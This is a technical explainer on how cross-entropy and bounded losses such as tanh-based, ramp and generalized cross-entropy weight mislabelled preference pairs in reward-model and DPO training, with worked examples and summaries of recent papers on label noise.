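# Cross-entropy and bounded losses in reward modelling: what each does with preference pairs the model confidently ranks the wrong way

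## Reward models, preference labels and the margin

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number scoring how good people would find the answer. Developers of language models train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a label marks one answer as better. A loss function turns each pair into a penalty, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the penalties. The usual loss, cross-entropy, gives the most influence over the parameters to pairs where the model scores the answer labelled worse far above the one labelled better. Some of those pairs are mislabelled, and bounded losses are an alternative that gives pairs misranked by such a wide gap almost no influence.

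Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF suits aims that nobody can write down as a rule, such as a helpful tone. Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no learned model of preferences, for tasks where a program can check the answer.

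InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, is a well-documented early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Any two answers in a ranking form a pair, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The team trained a reward model of 6 billion parameters on these pairs, then used its scores as the reward in PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to adjust the language model towards higher-scoring answers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists human annotators and prompted language models, alone or together, as the usual sources of preference labels.

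A simpler use of the scores is best-of-N sampling, in which a developer generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) stress in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that only the order of the scores matters here, because any transformation that keeps the order picks the same answer. PPO also depends on the size of the scores, since it weighs them against a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

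Labellers often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, two labellers chose the same answer 72.6% of the time. The earlier paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports agreement rates from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. A preference model therefore has to allow for labellers making different choices.

### From the Bradley-Terry model to cross-entropy

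The standard choice is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, sports teams included. Every item has a positive strength, and the chance that it wins a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an answer is e^r, where r is its score, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

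The logistic, or sigmoid, function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. As Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same book, adding the same constant to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

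Sun and colleagues spell out what the Bradley-Terry formula assumes about annotators. Each answer has one fixed true value. An annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias and picks the answer that looks better. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases has the same standard logistic distribution for every pair. Annotators then disagree often when the true values are close, but less as the gap grows. At a gap of five points, fewer than one annotator in a hundred would pick the worse answer.

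Now take a labelled pair and write

Δ = r(chosen) − r(rejected),

where "chosen" is the answer the label prefers. This difference is the margin. It is positive when the scores agree with the label and negative when they contradict it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the label that the annotator actually gave is σ(Δ). If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(Δ) over all pairs, and the method of maximum likelihood looks for the parameters that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each pair then contributes

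ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)),

and this is the cross-entropy loss, also called the logistic loss. The first name comes from classification, where the loss compares a label, which puts all its probability on one class, with the probabilities that a classifier predicts.

Treating preference pairs as independent is a simplification, because pairs from one ranking share answers. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch. The reward model is now usually a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the network's internal representation of the text at its last token into the score. Developers mostly train it for one pass over the data.

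The word "margin" has a second use in this literature. When Meta trained the reward models for its language model Llama 2, it subtracted an extra term from the score difference inside the loss, and Lambert calls that term the margin. Unlike Δ, which comes from the model's scores, this term comes from the annotator's rating and is larger when the annotator preferred the chosen answer more strongly.

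### One pair, and how it changes the model

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of 3, and the label marks A as better. The margin is 1 − 3 = −2. The predicted probability of the label is σ(−2) = 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12, and the loss is log(1 + e²) = 2.13. If the label had marked B as better, the margin would have been +2 and the loss 0.13. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) lists the same loss as 1.31 at a margin of −1 and 3.05 at −3.

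Training changes the parameters of the network, θ, and the margin moves as a consequence. The chain rule separates the two stages:

∇θ ℓ(Δ) = ℓ′(Δ) · ∇θ Δ.

Gradient descent takes a step against this gradient, so the pair's contribution to the update is the learning rate times

w(Δ) · ∇θ Δ, with w(Δ) = −ℓ′(Δ).

The first factor, the gradient weight, is a single number that sets how strongly the pair's gradient raises its margin. The second factor, ∇θ Δ = ∇θ r(chosen) − ∇θ r(rejected), is the direction in parameter space that raises that margin fastest. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss gives a weight of w(Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ), which is the probability the model assigns to the rejected answer, 0.88 in the example.

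At a given set of scores, replacing one loss with another changes only the gradient weight in this product. The other factor depends on the network and the two answers, and it can vary so much that a gradient weight near 1 does not guarantee a large update. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed that for the final linear layer, the size of this factor equals the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers. For the rest of the network, that distance bounds its size, given a smoothness assumption. When they grouped pairs with nearly the same gradient weight, the size of the full gradient still rose steadily with distance. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs received the smallest gradients on average. In these pairs, a correct solution and a subtly flawed one can have almost the same text.

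A pair with a large negative margin, like the one above, is confidently wrong. No fixed threshold defines "large", but at a margin of −2 the model already gives an 88% probability to the answer that the label rejects.

The margin alone does not show whether the model or the label is wrong. The model may have misjudged two answers that the annotator judged well, or the annotator may have clicked on the wrong one, and Δ is −2 in both cases. Δ can also be −2 when nobody has made a mistake. If the scores 1 and 3 were exactly right, the Bradley-Terry model would still predict that about one annotator in eight prefers A. Such labels can be common. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that 33.6% of 300,000 labels simulated from a Bradley-Terry model, without human annotators, differed from the noiseless label. This figure depends on how close the compared answers are,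 so it is not an estimate for other datasets.

### The same loss applied to a policy

Much of the research on noisy preference labels uses no separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers apply the cross-entropy loss to the language model itself, which the vocabulary of reinforcement learning calls the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual RLHF objective: maximise the reward, minus β times a measure of how far the policy π has drifted from a fixed reference model π_ref. The best policy for a given reward r has a known formula, and solving it for the reward gives

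r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

for prompt x and answer y. The term Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, far too expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels in the difference. What remains of the score is β times the log-probability ratio, the implicit reward. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and the loss is again log(1 + e^(−Δ)). The policy normally starts as a copy of the reference, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0 and every margin starts at zero.

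At the first step, no pair is confidently wrong, because each has a predicted probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse a linearised version of DPO in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. Each pair's update moves the parameters along the difference between its two answers' features, with a weight that shrinks as the pair's margin grows. In that model, a pair's own update always raises its margin, so the margin can become strongly negative only if updates from other pairs lower it.

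A negative margin also means something different for a policy. It means that training has shifted probability towards the rejected answer relative to the reference model, though the policy may still give the chosen answer a higher probability. A reward model has no reference to subtract, and because its linear layer is newly added, its margins need not all start at zero. Results on DPO therefore suggest what may happen in reward models, but they need to be checked there.

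### Flipped labels

Experimenters studying the effect of wrong labels need to know which labels are wrong, but nobody has a complete list for real preference data. They therefore usually take an existing dataset, treat its labels as correct and flip some at random. In the usual definition, given in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025), each label flips independently with probability ε, the flip rate. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information. Flipping a label swaps "chosen" and "rejected", which reverses the sign of the margin.

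Some papers measure label noise differently. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) defines the noise level as the share of labels that the experimenters made arbitrary, and at 100% the reward model performs near chance. With two possible labels, an arbitrary label is right half the time, so a noise level of 50% corresponds to a flip rate of 25%.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows how randomly flipping preference labels affects reward models trained with cross-entropy. Wu trained two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, at flip rates from 0 to 50%. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% up to a flip rate of 30% and fell to chance only at 50%. The average margin was far more sensitive and had halved at a flip rate of 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger, so a reward model can lose much of its signal while its accuracy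 hardly changes.

The flip rate in ordinary data is uncertain. Im and Li cite work that puts the noise in HH-RLHF above 25%. Agreement between labellers gives a rough check. If every disagreement came from independent random flips, two labellers would agree with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), and the 72.6% agreement reported for InstructGPT would imply a flip rate of about 16%. But some of that disagreement is surely real difference of opinion about responses of similar quality, which the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for.

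Random flips also imitate real errors poorly, because they are equally likely on every pair. At a true gap of five points, Bradley-Terry disagreement produces a contrary label less than 1% of the time, while a flip rate of 20% produces one about a fifth of the time. Artificial flipping thus turns many of the clearest comparisons into confidently wrong pairs. Human errors seem to be distributed differently, since *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports more of them on slight preferences than on strong ones. Which pairs are flipped also affects the results. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, he nearly destroyed the reward models' signal, but reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact.

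Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones at the same rate. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the effects on DPO policies of random label flips and flips that depend on the answers' length. At a flip rate of 10%, accuracy was 62.3% with random flips and 51.7% with length-dependent ones, compared with 63.3% without added noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair instead of a single rate, using the margin as one of the inputs.

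## Why cross-entropy keeps pushing on wrongly ranked pairs

The gradient weight of the cross-entropy loss takes one differentiation. With ℓ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)),

ℓ′(Δ) = −e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = −1 / (1 + e^Δ) = −σ(−Δ),

so w(Δ) = σ(−Δ), which is another way of writing 1 − σ(Δ). The weight is almost zero when the model confidently agrees with the label and almost 1 when the model confidently disagrees.

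| Margin Δ | Probability of the label, σ(Δ) | Loss | Gradient weight, σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 6.00 | 0.998 |

The loss grows without limit as Δ falls, but the weight never exceeds 1. When Δ is far below zero, the loss is almost exactly −Δ, so its slope is close to −1. A pair with Δ = −6 has about twice the loss of a pair with Δ = −3, but its weight is only about 5% larger.

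If p is the probability the model gives the label, the cross-entropy loss is −log p. Its slope with respect to p has size 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. But p barely responds to the margin there, because the sigmoid is flat at its ends, with slope p(1 − p). The pair's weight in the gradient is the product of these two slopes, 1 − p, which approaches 1 as p approaches zero. The tanh-based loss lacks the factor 1/p, so the flatness of the sigmoid makes its weight fade to zero.

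A confidently wrong pair has about twice the weight of a tie, which has a weight of 0.5. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025), which extends the Bradley-Terry likelihood to models that write out their reasoning before judging, correctly describes the corresponding factor as emphasising pairs whose label currently has a low probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) instead states that the weight makes gradients largest for pairs whose two answers get similar scores, which would be true only if the model ranked every pair as labelled.

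Some older losses push much harder than cross-entropy on wrongly ranked pairs. The exponential loss e^(−Δ), which the classification algorithm AdaBoost minimises, has a weight of e^(−Δ), or 403 at a margin of −6. The squared loss ½(1 − Δ)² has a weight of 1 − Δ, which is 7 at the same margin. Both weights grow without limit as the margin falls. When the margin is above 1, the squared loss has a negative weight, so it reduces the margin even though the model ranks the pair correctly.

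Under cross-entropy, correctly ranked pairs lose their gradient weight as training proceeds, while confidently wrong pairs keep theirs. A pair with a margin of −3 has 20 times the weight of a pair at +3, and for margins of −6 and +6 the ratio is 403. If 990 of 1,000 pairs have a margin of +6 and the other ten have a margin of −6, the 990 have a combined weight of about 2.4 and the ten about 10, so 1% of the data supplies 80% of the total gradient weight.

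### Why maximum likelihood calls for a strong push

If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, contrary labels deserve this much weight, because a label to which a reward model gave a very low probability is strong evidence against that model. Suppose one reward model gives a label a margin of −6 and another scores the two answers equally. The label had a probability of about 0.0025 under the first model and 0.5 under the second, so it favours the second by about 200 to 1. The opposite label would have favoured the first model by only 2 to 1.

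The strong push also keeps margins at the right size. Suppose the true score of answer A is 3 points above that of answer B, so that about 95.3% of annotators prefer A and 4.7% prefer B. If the model has the scores right, each label for A widens the gap with a weight of 0.047 and each label for B narrows it with a weight of 0.953. The average push is 0.953 × 0.047 in both directions, so the gap stays at 3. If the labels for B had a smaller weight, the gap would grow past 3 and the model would become overconfident.

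This defence fails when labels have causes that the Bradley-Terry model leaves out. At a true gap of 6, the model predicts about one contrary label in 400. If annotators also click on the wrong answer once in 100 comparisons, those slips account for about four in five of the contrary labels at that gap. The likelihood has no term for slips, so it treats each one as a real judgement.

The two pushes then cancel at too small a gap. With a flip rate of 16%, about 81% of the labels favour A instead of 95%, and the gap settles at 1.4 instead of 3, with A still ahead. This helps to explain why random flips in Wu's experiments halved the average margin of reward models long before their accuracy collapsed.

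### One mislabelled pair against a hundred correct ones

In that example, the correct and incorrect labels were for the same two answers, so they had equally strong effects on the parameters when given equal weight. Real pairs differ in how strongly they affect the parameters, so one incorrect label can outweigh many correct ones.

Take a reward model with a single parameter θ, which scores an answer as θ times some feature of it. In 100 correctly labelled pairs, the chosen answer has one unit more of the feature than the rejected answer, so each margin is θ. In one mislabelled pair, the chosen answer has 50 units less, so the margin is −50θ. Each pair pulls on θ with its gradient weight times its feature difference. Training stops when the pulls cancel:

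100 σ(−θ) = 50 σ(50θ).

The solution is near θ = 0.067, where both sides are about 48. At that value, the 100 correct pairs have a predicted probability of 0.52, barely better than chance. Without the bad pair, the right-hand side would be zero, so θ would keep growing, though ever more slowly, and the predicted probability of the correct labels would approach 1.

The model never fits the bad label, which still has a margin of about −3.4 and a probability of 0.03 when training stops. The bad pair does damage anyway because its weight at that margin is 0.97, so it pulls on θ with almost its full 50 units, while each correct pair pulls with a little under half a unit. If its feature difference had been above 100, the bad pair would have pulled θ below zero, and the model would have ranked all 100 correct pairs the wrong way.

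The label error alone would do little harm. If the mislabelled pair had a feature difference of −1, θ would settle at 4.6 and the correct pairs would have a probability of 0.99. The harm in the original example depends on both a weight that stays high and an unusually large feature difference. Losses with unlimited weights do even worse on that example, with θ settling at 0.019 under the squared loss and 0.014 under the exponential loss. Capping the weight limits the harm, but a pair's total influence is still unlimited because its feature difference has no cap.

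### Distance between the two answers

In a neural reward model, the distance between the internal representations of the two answers plays the part of the feature difference. Xie and colleagues, who showed that this distance scales the gradient at the final layer, also tested a remedy. Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖,

where h is the representation that feeds the scoring layer and μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches. The factor counts as a constant during differentiation, so the model cannot lower its loss by moving the representations apart. A pair at average distance keeps its usual influence, a distant pair loses some and a close pair gains some.

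NormBT raised RewardBench accuracy over plain cross-entropy by 1.2 to 1.7 points in all four combinations of two small language models, gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and two sets of 80,000 preference pairs. For gemma-2b-it on the Unified-Feedback data, accuracy rose from 72.25% to 73.57%. Most of the gain came from the reasoning category, which rose by 5.3 points on average. On the pairs where the two losses led to different rankings, NormBT's advantage was clearest when the answers had similar representations, as the analysis of the gradient predicts. In a best-of-N test with 1,000 prompts and up to 402 candidate answers to each, reward models trained with NormBT also picked answers that a larger reward model scored higher.

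In the one-parameter example, the same division would remove almost all of the damage. The balance becomes 100σ(−θ) = σ(50θ), so θ settles near 4.6 and the correct pairs get a probability of 0.99. But NormBT does not change the gradient weight, and its scaling does not depend on whether a label is right. A pair at a tenth of the average distance gets ten times its former push, even if its label is wrong. Annotators may well make more mistakes on nearly identical answers, where the deciding flaw is easy to miss. The reported gains come from the two datasets with their published labels, so they do not show how well the method works as the flip rate rises.

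### Scores that keep growing

Because σ(−Δ) is never exactly zero, cross-entropy keeps widening the margins of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how these margins grow. A score is the product of the scoring layer's vector length, the length of the answer's hidden state (its internal representation) and the cosine of the angle between them. The scoring layer's length was about 1 both before and after training, across four random seeds per model. But the distance between the hidden states of the two answers in a pair grew, and it became more uneven from pair to pair. Hong and colleagues argue that this spread makes reward models unreliable on unfamiliar answers.

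The proposed remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss. The penalty is the square of the average score across all chosen and rejected answers in a batch, multiplied by a strength coefficient λ.

The main experiment used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and 51,200 training pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with answers from 17 models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the reference rankings in place of true human preference. Hong and colleagues measured agreement with these rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A reward model trained with plain cross-entropy reached 0.705 on new prompts with answers from the same 17 models, but only 0.587 when the answers came from four other models. The penalised version agreed best with ArmoRM on all four test sets. A variant that pushed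 the scores apart even more was consistently less accurate than plain cross-entropy, which fits the explanation.

In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 80,000 curated pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle comparisons. With λ = 0.01, accuracy on the hardest comparisons rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, but accuracy on the easy ones fell from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. They put more trust in the hard comparisons because earlier work had found that accuracy on these tracks the quality of a policy trained on the reward model. They chose the milder λ = 0.001 for their own policy training. Average answer length was 1,337, down from 2,180 with plain cross-entropy, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.41% to 9.02%.

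However, this explanation has a gap, because the penalty in the printed formula is the square of the batch's average score. Its derivative is the same for every answer in the batch, so it does not single out extreme scores. A batch of two answers scored +100 and −100, for example, has an average of zero and incurs no penalty. The paper gives a derivative proportional to each answer's own score, which would follow from averaging the squared scores instead, and that penalty would restrain outliers. The printed penalty mostly fixes the common level of the scores, which does not affect the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

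Xie and colleagues also tried the penalty on gemma-2b-it with Unified-Feedback and saw no benefit. RewardBench accuracy was 72.23%, compared with 72.25% for plain cross-entropy, and the reasoning score was a point lower. Because this is a single setting on a different benchmark, it is stronger evidence against a general improvement than against the gain on RM-Bench's hardest comparisons.

### Repeated passes over the same labels

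The one-parameter model could not fit its bad label because every pair depended on the same parameter. In a network with billions of parameters, an update can raise one pair's margin through details peculiar to its text, such as an unusual phrase, and leave most other margins nearly unchanged. Each pair in a typical dataset also has only one label, so the cancelling between annotators' labels that protects the margins in the many-annotator example does not happen within a pair.

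During the first pass over the data, each pair contributes to one parameter update. By the second pass, the correctly labelled pairs that the model has learned have small gradient weights, while a mislabelled pair that it still ranks against its label has a weight near 1. Suppose each visit raises a pair's own margin by twice its gradient weight, and other pairs have no effect on it. Over four passes, the margin of a mislabelled pair that starts at −6 moves to −4.0, −2.0, −0.3 and +0.9. Its weight drops below one half only after the margin crosses zero, when the model already ranks the pair according to its wrong label.

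Reports from developers fit this account, though none isolates the effect of wrong labels. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, describes high memorisation in reward models and a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second pass over the same data. Cohere therefore trained for one pass on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model trained from a language model with 72 billion parameters performed best after a single pass. Repetition can also explain the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw within one pass, since each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs.

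*RewardBench 2* (2025) lists several projects that got strong results from two or more passes over the data, so a second pass is not always harmful. Curated data may be part of the reason, because it contains fewer wrong labels to memorise. Learning rate and model size also affect how much each pass changes a pair's score margin, and these projects did not hold them constant.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, which considers reward models that learn from a rating of each single answer. If the label is wrong with probability ρ, the expected training loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss on the true label plus ρ times the loss on a wrong one. They conclude that minimising this loss forces the model to memorise errors, but the formula alone doesn't imply that. With two possible labels and ρ below one half, the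 prediction that minimises expected cross-entropy is less confident than it should be but still favours the right label. To memorise errors, a model must be flexible enough to fit the one label that each item actually received.

Pan and colleagues also ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for likely label errors, on public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the examples in HelpSteer and 39% of those in HH-RLHF. Some of these flags may be wrong, because Cleanlab relies on a model's predictions and can flag a correct label that the model has trouble predicting.

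Direct measurements of memorisation in reward models complicate this explanation. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 copies of a reward model built on a 1-billion-parameter language model, each on a different but overlapping subset of a preference dataset. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. Memorisation of a pair was measured as the average probability that models trained on it gave its label, minus the average from models not trained on it. They repeated this for two datasets, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and Community (137,000 pairs).

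Few pairs had high memorisation scores, and pairs with a large gap between the human ratings of the two answers were overrepresented among them. The models did much better on these clear-cut pairs after training on them, but hardly any better than usual when the pairs were new to them. If the gradient weight alone determined what a model memorises, the confidently wrong pairs should have had the highest scores. The set-up may explain part of the result, since the training loss for PRISM included the users' rating gaps, but the pattern was similar for Community, whose loss did not include them. Another reason is that σ(−Δ) never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margin of an easy pair wherever nothing opposes the increase.

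One finding is closer to what we would expect from the gradient weight. The answers in PRISM come from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to favour the style of some of them. When a user had rejected an answer from a favoured model, the reward models did badly on pairs they had not trained on but much less badly on pairs they had, because they had memorised these exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues did not mark which labels were wrong, so some of the exceptions may be labelling mistakes and others sound judgements that a weak model had given a good answer.

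## How tanh and other bounded losses stop the updates

For the gradient weight of a confidently wrong pair to fade, the loss has to flatten out as the margin falls. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a convenient building block because it levels off at −1 and +1. By definition, tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)). Setting x = Δ/2 and dividing top and bottom by e^(Δ/2) gives

tanh(Δ/2) = (1 − e^(−Δ)) / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = 2σ(Δ) − 1,

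and therefore

(1 − tanh(Δ/2)) / 2 = 1 − σ(Δ) = σ(−Δ).

The tanh-based loss is the probability the model gives to the rejected answer, so it never exceeds 1. It is near 0 when the model agrees with the label and 0.5 at a tie. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses the same identity for DPO policies, with tanh(Δ/2) as a measure of agreement between model and annotator.

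With p = σ(Δ) for the probability of the label, the gradient weight is

w(Δ) = σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) = p(1 − p).

The bounded loss's weight, p(1 − p), is 0.25 at a tie, 0.045 at a margin of −3 and 0.0025 at −6. It is the same at Δ and −Δ, so a pair at −6 gets as little weight as a pair at +6, which the model has already learned. Cross-entropy's weight, 1 − p, is larger by a factor of 1/p = 1 + e^(−Δ), which is 2 at a tie, 21 at −3 and 404 at −6.

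In image classification, the same loss appears as mean absolute error, which for two classes equals 2(1 − p). Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, attributed its robustness to giving every example equal weight, which is true of the slope with respect to p. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, objected that the slope with respect to the network's scores gives each example a weight proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest for uncertain examples.

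### How long a wrong pair stays wrong

Take a pair whose margin responds only to its own updates, scale the problem so that ∇θ Δ has length 1, and let the training steps become very small. The margin then rises at the rate dΔ/dt = w(Δ), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The time needed to climb from −6 to 0 is the integral of 1/w(Δ) over that range. For cross-entropy, 1/w = 1 + e^Δ, and the time is

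6 + 1 − e^(−6) ≈ 7.

For the tanh-based loss, 1/w = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ), and the time is

12 + e^6 − e^(−6) ≈ 415.

The first step of that climb, from −6 to −5, takes 257 of the 415 units of time. Starting from −3, a pair takes 4 units with cross-entropy and 26 with the tanh-based loss. Starting from −10, it takes 11 with cross-entropy and about 22,000 with the tanh-based loss. The escape time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the starting margin under cross-entropy, but exponentially under the tanh-based loss.

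The two losses behave almost alike on pairs that the model already ranks as labelled. Widening a margin from 0 to +6 takes 408 units with cross-entropy and 415 with the tanh-based loss. A small part of the difference on wrongly ranked pairs comes from scale, because the tanh-based loss has half of cross-entropy's weight at a tie. Doubling the tanh-based loss would make the weights at a tie equal, but a pair with a margin of −6 would still take 208 units to escape, 30 times as long as with cross-entropy.

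Repeated passes over the data do little to change this. In the earlier four-pass example, where cross-entropy took a mislabelled pair from −6 to +0.9, the tanh-based loss would leave it at −5.98. A correct label on a pair the model has badly misjudged would take effect just as slowly.

In practice, updates from other pairs can move a pair's margin much faster than its own updates do. This also explains how mislabelled pairs end up with large negative margins. When all margins start near zero, correct and incorrect labels get almost the same weight. If most labels are correct and the pairs have something in common, updates from the majority push the mislabelled pairs' margins down, and the mislabelled pairs' own updates then shrink. In the one-parameter example with 100 correct pairs and one mislabelled pair, the mislabelled pair's updates fade and the model goes on to learn the correct pairs.

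Wang and colleagues observed this kind of protection, and its drawback, in an image classifier. They gave wrong labels to 40% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. The network trained with cross-entropy learned to reproduce 75.0% of the wrong labels and 96.2% of the correct ones. The network trained with mean absolute error reproduced 8.1% of the wrong labels but only 74.3% of the correct ones. Its accuracy on test images was 66.9%, against 63.3% with cross-entropy.

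A bounded loss can severely limit learning, even when the labels are clean. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on clean labels with mean absolute error for 2,000 passes through the data, and its test accuracy never exceeded 38.29%. With cross-entropy, the network reached 39.92% after seven passes. The problem is probably less severe for reward models. An untrained classifier with 100 classes gives the correct class a probability of about 0.01, so nearly every example starts with a very small weight. A reward model chooses between two answers and typically starts near p = 0.5, where the tanh-based weight is highest.

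### Moving the cut-off

The factor of one half in tanh(Δ/2) can be changed. For a positive constant k, the loss (1 − tanh(kΔ/2))/2 = σ(−kΔ) gives a weight of k·σ(kΔ)σ(−kΔ). A larger k raises the weight at a tie but narrows the range of margins over which it stays high.

| k | Weight at 0 | Margins where the weight is half its peak | Weight at −6 | Time from −6 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | ±3.5 | 0.023 | 104 |
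| 1 | 0.25 | ±1.8 | 0.0025 | 415 |
| 2 | 0.5 | ±0.9 | 0.000012 | 40,700 |

Using tanh(Δ) instead of tanh(Δ/2) sets k = 2, and a pair that starts at a margin of −6 then takes about 100 times as long to correct. In DPO, β has a similar effect because it scales the margin.

A fixed k also becomes stricter during training if the margins grow. Luo and colleagues had this problem with their method, which reduces the influence of comparisons that the policy contradicts. As the policy's margins grew, a fixed threshold flagged a growing share of comparisons. They therefore divide each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation before deciding which comparisons to trust. The same division could make the cut-off of a tanh-based loss scale with a reward model's scores, but it would not help distinguish bad labels from hard pairs.

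### Other losses with a ceiling

The ramp loss equals 1 for margins below −1 and 0 for margins above +1, and falls linearly between them as (1 − Δ)/2. Pairs inside that range have a weight of 0.5, and pairs outside it have a weight of exactly zero. A pair with a margin of −6 therefore contributes to training only if updates from other pairs raise its margin above −1.

Two related losses have similar names but no upper bound. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − Δ), is used in support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Its weight is 0 for margins above 1 and 1 for every margin below that, however negative. The unhinged loss, 1 − Δ, removes the cut-off at zero loss, so its weight is 1 everywhere. Both losses therefore keep updating the model on pairs it ranks the wrong way. Zhang and Sabuncu use the name "unhinged" for the tanh-based loss, 1 − p, which is linear in the probability rather than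 the margin.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, class the tanh-based, ramp and unhinged losses as symmetric because each loss's values at Δ and −Δ sum to the same constant for every Δ. Symmetry brings guarantees against random label flips, but a loss can be symmetric without its weight fading, as the unhinged loss shows.

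Zhang and Sabuncu wanted some of the robustness of mean absolute error without its slow training. Their generalized cross-entropy is

(1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1.

As q approaches 0, the loss approaches cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is the tanh-based loss. The loss never exceeds 1/q. Its weight is p^q(1 − p), which is cross-entropy's weight multiplied by p^q, and it peaks at Δ = log q. With q = 0.7, a value used on CIFAR-10, the peak is at Δ = −0.36, so pairs the model ranks slightly wrongly get the largest weight. When Δ is far below zero, the weight shrinks roughly as e^(qΔ), and it shrinks more slowly when q is smaller.

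Zhang and Sabuncu also proposed a truncated version, in which the loss is constant once p falls below a threshold. They used a threshold of 0.5 in their experiments. With preference pairs, that threshold would give no weight to any pair the model ranks against its label. They warned that a high threshold can discard most examples early in training. A reward model with arbitrary initial scores would at first discard about half of its pairs, whether or not their labels were correct.

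Squared error is another option if it is applied to the probability rather than the margin. The loss (1 − p)² = σ(−Δ)² is at most 1. Its weight, 2p(1 − p)², peaks at p = 1/3, where the margin is −0.69. It gives very wrong pairs about twice the weight that the tanh-based loss does, and well-learned pairs far less. The Savage loss, developed for robust classification, is the same expression with 2Δ in place of Δ.

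| Loss | Ceiling | Weight at 0 | Weight at −3 | Weight at −6 | Time from −6 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinged or hinge | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Cross-entropy | none | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 7 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.015 | 99 |
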